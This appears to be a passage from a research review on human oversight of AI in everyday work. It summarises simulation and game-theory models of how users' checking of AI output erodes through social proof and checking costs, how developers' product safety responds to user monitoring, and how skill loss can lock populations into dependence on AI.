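There is little evidence about oversight in ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, reports that most research consists of either controlled experiments on artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument. Regulators therefore have little research to consult when they want to know whether a particular arrangement works, and they cannot determine this from a high approval rate.

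Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer notices them. The deployer then knows the right answer in advance, which it doesn't with most of the measures in use. An overseer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has a catch rate of 60%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. With 200 planted errors and the same catch rate, the range narrows to roughly 53% to 67%. An agency in the earlier example could use this test to check whether its overseers' catch rate exceeds the one-fifth they need.

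Errors planted to test overseers have to resemble real ones, and someone must remove any that the overseers miss before they do harm. Overseers may also learn to recognize planted errors, or work more carefully only while they expect a test. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff. If an employer punished missed errors, overseers would have a reason to reject everything doubtful. They would then catch more errors but also discard much of the system's good advice. A fair test would therefore also count how often overseers reject correct output.

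## When the whole loop is stable and when it is not

An overseer who catches 60% of planted errors this year may catch fewer next year, because colleagues have stopped checking or the developer has noticed that nobody checks. Models of whole populations can show where such changes lead.

A population is in equilibrium when everyone's responses to the situation leave it unchanged. The equilibrium is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance, as trust does in the single-user model. A stable equilibrium can still be bad. For example, an office where nobody checks anything can stay that way for years.

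Amplifying feedback can give a population two stable equilibria, such as one where most people check the system's output and one where hardly anyone does. A small change can then move the population from one to the other, and undoing the change may not move it back. This dependence on history is called hysteresis.

Corrective feedback can cause cycles if it arrives late. Users stop checking while a product is good, which leads the developer to cut corners, and users start checking again only after the harm is done.

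Two models from 2026 cover different parts of the loop. In one, users watch each other while the AI stays the same. In the other, developers react to how closely users check the AI.

### Users who see what others do

Ahana Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulates 400 people who each face 100 tasks. (This is not the Biswas who led the belief-updating experiment.) For every task, a person works alone, accepts the AI's answer unchecked, or checks it. A right answer scores 1 and a partly right one 0.5. The value a person sees in each option is:

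- Working alone: the chance of succeeding alone, minus the effort.
- Accepting: the score the person expects from the AI, minus a small cost of using it.
- Checking: the expected score after catching and fixing some of the AI's errors, minus the same small cost and the cost of checking.

People usually pick the most valuable option, but not always. The odds of choosing one option over another are e^(θ × difference in value), so a higher θ means people pick the more valuable option more consistently.

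Suppose a user thinks the AI is right 40% of the time, partly right 20% and wrong 40%. Accepting its answer is then worth 0.50, leaving out a small deduction that applies to both accepting and checking. Suppose also that checking raises the score of partly right answers from 0.5 to 0.75 and catches 60% of wrong ones, and that the user corrects 40% of those caught. If the effort of checking lowers the score by 0.15, checking is worth 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.15, or 0.496. The two values are nearly equal, so the user checks about half the time.

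Social proof changes this. Biswas adds *s* × (share of peers who accepted unchecked last time) to the value of accepting. If *s* is 0.3 and half the user's peers accepted unchecked, the value of accepting rises by 0.15. With θ at 10, the odds of accepting rather than checking go from about even to almost 5 to 1, even though the user's trust in the AI hasn't increased.

A simplified version has only two options, accepting unchecked and being careful. The share of people who accept, *u*, is in equilibrium when

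*u* = σ(θ(*su* − *c*))

Here *c* is how much better being careful is than accepting, ignoring social proof. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. The right-hand side gives the share who will accept next time if a share *u* accepts now.

More than one equilibrium can exist only if, at some level of *u*, an extra person who accepts leads more than one other person to accept. The steepest slope of σ is 1/4, so each extra person can lead at most θ*s*/4 others to accept. Tipping therefore requires θ*s* > 4.

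That condition is necessary but not sufficient, because *c* must also lie in the right range. With θ = 10 and *s* = 0.6, θ*s* is 6. The edges of the range come from the points where the slope is exactly 1:

*u* = ½ × (1 ± √(1 − 4/θ*s*)), or 0.21 and 0.79

Putting these into *c* = *su* − (1/θ) × ln(*u*/(1 − *u*)) gives 0.26 and 0.34. When *c* is between those values, there are three equilibria. Two are stable, and the unstable one separates them.

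| Advantage of being careful (*c*) | Stable shares who accept unchecked | Dividing line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 96% | none |
| 0.27 | 12% or 95% | 34% |
| 0.30 | 7% or 93% | 50% |
| 0.33 | 5% or 88% | 66% |
| 0.35 | 4% | none |

At *c* = 0.30, the share of people in an office who accept without checking falls to 7% if it starts at 45%, but rises to 93% if it starts at 55%. If a redesign makes checking more tedious and lowers *c* from 0.35 to 0.25, that share rises from 4% to 96%. Partly repairing the design, so that *c* returns to 0.30, leaves the share at 93%. Most people go back to checking only if *c* rises above 0.34.

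### Erosion without a tipping point

The full simulation did not tip. Biswas ran it with a poor AI and hard tasks, raising *s* step by step from 0 to 0.6. The share of tasks on which people checked the answer fell from 0.29 to 0.002. Overreliance, which here weights each unchecked answer by how wrong it was, rose from 0.30 to 0.52. At every value of *s*, populations that started with high trust ended in the same place as those that started with low trust, even when θ was 30, so there was no hysteresis.

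The simplified equation treats everyone as identical. In the simulation, people differ in ability and face different tasks, so they give up checking at different points, and the advantage of being careful changes as they learn. Biswas therefore expects checking in real workplaces to decline gradually as social proof grows. This would be harder to notice than a sudden drop but easier to reverse, because without hysteresis, removing the cause is enough to restore checking.

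In this model, social proof increases overreliance, but contact with other users alone does not. If two programmers with trust of 0.9 and 0.5 pool their experience, both may move to 0.7, but their average trust stays the same. Overreliance was 0.30 to 0.31 without social proof and about 0.51 with it, whether or not a few people had far more connections than the rest.

The pattern of connections mattered when people passed on opinions instead of experiences. Making the best-connected people the most sceptical lowered average trust from 0.530 to 0.455 and overreliance from 0.299 to 0.272. Making them the most trusting raised average trust slightly but hardly changed behaviour.

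The result depends heavily on whether people skip checks because others do. *Less Deliberate in Teams* (2026) offers some support from students who used language models for coursework. In team assignments, 32.6% reported no checking, 25 percentage points more than when the same students worked alone. But this could also be because teammates divide the work, and each may assume that another will check. The share reporting no checking was highest in the first team project (61.4%) and then fell, whereas a cascade should have made it rise.

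There is better evidence that people copy others' decisions to use AI, though neither finding below concerns checking. *Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025) asked people to imagine being a new analyst whose report had disappointed a client. Participants felt more regret if they had departed from what others in the firm did. Using AI brought more regret than asking a senior colleague, but the difference was smaller where AI was the norm. The paper also cites a 2018 study by Alexander and others in which seeing other people use AI raised adoption more than learning how accurate it was.

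### Three remedies compared

Biswas tested remedies with the poor AI, hard tasks and *s* set to 0.3. In the table, regret is the average value people lost by not choosing the best available option.

| Condition | Change to the model | Share of tasks checked | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | None | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Visible checking | Peers' checking adds up to 1.0 to the value of checking | 1.00 | 0.07 |
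| Weaker social proof | The greatest pull towards accepting falls from 0.3 to 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Cheaper checking | The average cost of checking falls from 0.15 to about 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The coding assistant could make checking visible by showing, for example, that three colleagues ran the tests before approving a change. It could weaken social proof by no longer showing how many people accepted the change immediately.

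The ranking is less certain than it looks because the remedies were not equally strong. Visible checking could add 1.0 to the value of checking, more than three times the largest opposing effect. When this effect was set lower, checking recovered only partly. Visible checking also works by imitation, and it led people to check every answer. This is sensible with a poor AI and hard tasks but would waste effort on easy tasks with a good AI.

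Weaker social proof and easier checking are a fairer comparison. Weaker social proof lowers the value of accepting by up to 0.12, and easier checking raises the value of checking by about 0.11. Their effects on checking were also fairly close, at 0.17 and 0.12 respectively.

Easier checking looks worst on regret, which rose from 0.22 to 0.24. But people may have done no worse than before, because regret compares a person's choice with the best one available, and easier checking improves the best choice. Someone who still accepts everything unchecked now falls further short of it.

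Biswas also found that the cost of checking influenced overreliance in these difficult conditions more than any other setting measured. It also has a large effect in the simplified equation near a tipping point, where raising *c* from 0.33 to 0.35 cuts unchecked acceptance from 88% to 4%. The cost of checking therefore matters, even though one particular reduction in it was too small to overcome social proof in the simulation.

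### Developers who respond to checking

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) simulates developers who choose whether to build safely and users who choose whether to adopt a product and how often to monitor it. The AI in these simulations never gets better or worse. In this model, trust means monitoring less, so it is a behaviour rather than an attitude. The definition comes from *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025), which found that checking a partner only occasionally, once the partner has earned trust, does well in a wide range of repeated games.

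A user and a developer interact for ten rounds. In each round, a safe product is worth 4 to the user and an unsafe one −0.8. The developer earns 4 whenever the user adopts, loses 0.5 by building safely, and incurs a penalty of 0.1 when the user adopts an unsafe product. Each check reduces the user's payoff by *m*. A user who checks adopts an unsafe product once and then stops adopting, so both sides' payoffs from that round are averaged over all ten. The table gives average payoffs per round.

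| User's strategy | User, safe product | User, unsafe product | Developer, safe product | Developer, unsafe product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt, never check | 4 | −0.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Check every round | 4 − *m* | −0.08 − *m* | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Check less after three good rounds | 4 − 0.475*m* | −0.08 − *m* | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| Check less after three bad rounds | 4 − *m* | −0.08 − 0.475*m* | 3.5 | 0.39 |

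Under the last two strategies, users check in three rounds and then in a quarter of the other seven, or 4.75 checks in ten rounds. Trusting the system after a good record therefore cuts the number of checks by about half.

Users and developers both tend to copy whoever in their own group earns more. Bashir and colleagues identify three main outcomes that can be stable:

| Outcome | Condition for stability |
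|---|---|
| Nobody adopts, and products are unsafe | Unsafe products harm users on balance |
| Everyone adopts, and products are unsafe | Unsafe products still benefit users on balance, and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety |
| Everyone adopts, and products are safe | The penalty is larger than the cost of safety |

If unsafe products are harmful and the penalty is large, the first and last outcomes are both stable, and which one a population reaches depends on its history. No user checks in any of the three outcomes, because a user who already knows what to expect gains nothing by checking. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that users must never trust developers fully, since users do trust them fully in its one desirable equilibrium, where the penalty alone keeps products safe. The warning makes sense when penalties are too small, and also before a population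 reaches equilibrium, when checking affects which outcome prevails.

### Safe adoption, cycles and collapse

In the main runs, the penalty was 0.1 and building safely cost 0.5, so they did not meet the condition for stable safe adoption. Developers had a reason to build safely only if enough users checked. Suppose everyone adopts and a share *q* of users check. An unsafe product earns 3.9 × (1 − *q*) + 0.39 × *q*, and a safe one earns 3.5. The safe product earns more when *q* is above about 11%.

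A minority of checkers can therefore protect everyone. The threat of losing customers is the main deterrent, since an unsafe developer loses nine rounds of sales with each checker. If customers came back for two rounds instead of ten, 21% would have to check. Raising the penalty to 0.4 would cut the required share to 3%, so penalties and checking can partly replace each other.

The loop is vulnerable because people who check products bear the burden of checking, while everyone shares the benefit. When products are safe, people who never check do better than those who do, so others copy them. Once fewer than 11% of people check, developers who cut corners also do better than those who don't.

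Whether checking recovers depends on how much effort it takes. The middle column below follows from the payoffs and shows when some form of checking is a user's best choice, with *m* = 0.1 representing low effort.

| Cost of a check (*m*) | Share of safe developers at which checking is best | What happened in the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3% to 93% | Developers converged on safe products, and most users kept checking |
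| 0.5 | 8% to 49% | Checking and safety rose and fell in cycles |
| 1 | 16% to 20% | Users first adopted without checking, then stopped adopting, and safe building fell to zero |

When the cost of checking was 0.5, users who always adopt became the largest group while products were safe. Developers then switched to unsafe products, which made checking worthwhile again, and as checkers returned, developers moved back towards safety. When the cost is 1, checking is the best choice only within a very narrow range. If products are unsafe, a user who checks loses at least 0.56 a round, not much less than the 0.8 lost by adopting blindly. A user who gives up the product loses nothing, so users leave before enough checkers return.

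When checking has a low cost, safe adoption can last a long time without being a true equilibrium. If checking costs anything at all, people who never check earn slightly more than those who do while products are safe. Their numbers should grow slowly until making products safe is no longer profitable.

The cost at which safety breaks down also depends on how people learn. Bashir and colleagues repeated the exercise with users and developers who learned from their own results instead of copying others. Safe products survived at a cost of 1, partly because users checked less after a good record. More developers became unsafe at 1.5, and both adoption and safety collapsed at 2. Higher costs again reduced safety, but neither 0.5 nor 1 should be read as a threshold for real products.

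### Why the cost of checking matters more in one model

In Biswas's model, checking improves the answer only for the user who does it and does not change the AI, so people who never check lose nothing when others stop. Social proof also discourages checking, and making it modestly easier cannot offset that.

When developers respond to users' checks, each check also helps keep the product safe for other people. Making checks easier can keep the share of users who check above the level at which safety is more profitable for developers, and a small change near that level can reverse every developer's choice. Bashir and colleagues' model does not include social proof, although people in it copy others who earn more.

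The two mechanisms could reinforce each other. If seeing others accept answers without checking them reduced checking to 0.2% of tasks, as in the strongest simulation, almost no one would still be checking to hold a developer to account. The comparison is loose because the checks are on single answers in one model and on a whole product in the other. But it suggests that making checking visible, as well as easy, would be more valuable where developers respond to it.

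*Machine Learning Model Trading with Verification under Information Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a buyer and a seller of AI models. When checking costs more than it can save, the buyer does not check and the seller always delivers the lowest quality. The seller does the same when checking is affordable but exposes deception too rarely. Bashir and colleagues leave out this second case by assuming that a check always reveals whether a product is safe.

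### Where explanations fit

Neither model includes explanations, but both have terms that an explanation could change. In Biswas's model, an explanation that helps users check reduces the effort of checking or raises the chance of catching an error, while one that reassures them raises the score they expect from the AI. An explanation that does both may leave people checking no more than before, as in the earlier formula for when checking is worthwhile.

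In Bashir and colleagues' model, an explanation would lower *m*. They have in mind audits, evaluation reports and standard documentation, which describe how a developer built and tested a product. The coding assistant's note on a single change is poor evidence of that. If a note makes users feel they have checked when they have not, it moves them into the group that always adopts, and developers lose a reason to build safely.

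### What both models leave out

Developers in these models never misread their users. Those in Bashir and colleagues' model respond only to sales, penalties and costs. They do not mistake quick approvals for satisfaction, train on thumbs-up clicks or remove an approval step, so the model omits a large part of the developer-level loop. They also have only two options, to be always safe or always unsafe, whereas a real company could build a good product, wait until customers stopped checking and then cut corners. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* did include partners who build trust to exploit it, and occasional checking still did well against them, but both sides in its games have the same choices.

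Penalties are fixed too. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) presents an earlier model that includes regulators as a third group. In that model, safe products and user trust emerge only if regulators have an incentive to do their job. One solution is for users to trust products only where regulation is effective, provided that regulation does not cost too much. A law that sets a large penalty may therefore change little if nobody gains by enforcing it.

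Both models also assume that users' skills stay constant, although doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study seemed to lose theirs. In Biswas's formula, the benefit of catching a wrong answer depends on the chance of spotting it multiplied by the chance of then correcting it. If skill loss halved both chances, three-quarters of that benefit would disappear.

Models of skill loss show hysteresis, unlike the simulation of social proof. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, sets the value of an expert's unaided work at 1. A population of experts takes up AI only when AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. If skills adapt at the model's standard rate, a population that has come to rely entirely on AI returns to unaided work only when the value of AI-assisted work falls below 0.32. People who go back start with almost no skill, and most give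 up before they have regained enough for others to imitate them. A period of low prices could therefore leave a population dependent on AI after prices rise again.

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, find a similar gap when AI-assisted work also loses value as more people produce it. In a simplified version, adoption jumps when the benefit of AI reaches about 0.93 and falls back only when the benefit drops to about 0.33. If people stick with one way of working for longer, this lock-in weakens, but the population can split into skilled independent workers and people who depend on AI. These two models don't include checking or a developer, so they cannot show whether skill loss would also lead to worse products.

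None of these models has been fitted to records of how people use AI. Biswas reports that the simulation reproduces three known patterns, including the loss of trust after people see a poor AI fail. But the model was built to produce one of the three, the cascade, and it matches only the direction of the other two.

Biswas proposes measuring how often people check each task, how that rate changes with what they see colleagues do, and how their trust changes after checked and unchecked use. A company could collect much of this data by showing colleagues' checks to some teams and not to others. The developer's response would be harder to test, because it may take several releases to appear and a developer has little reason to publish evidence that it cut corners when customers stopped checking.
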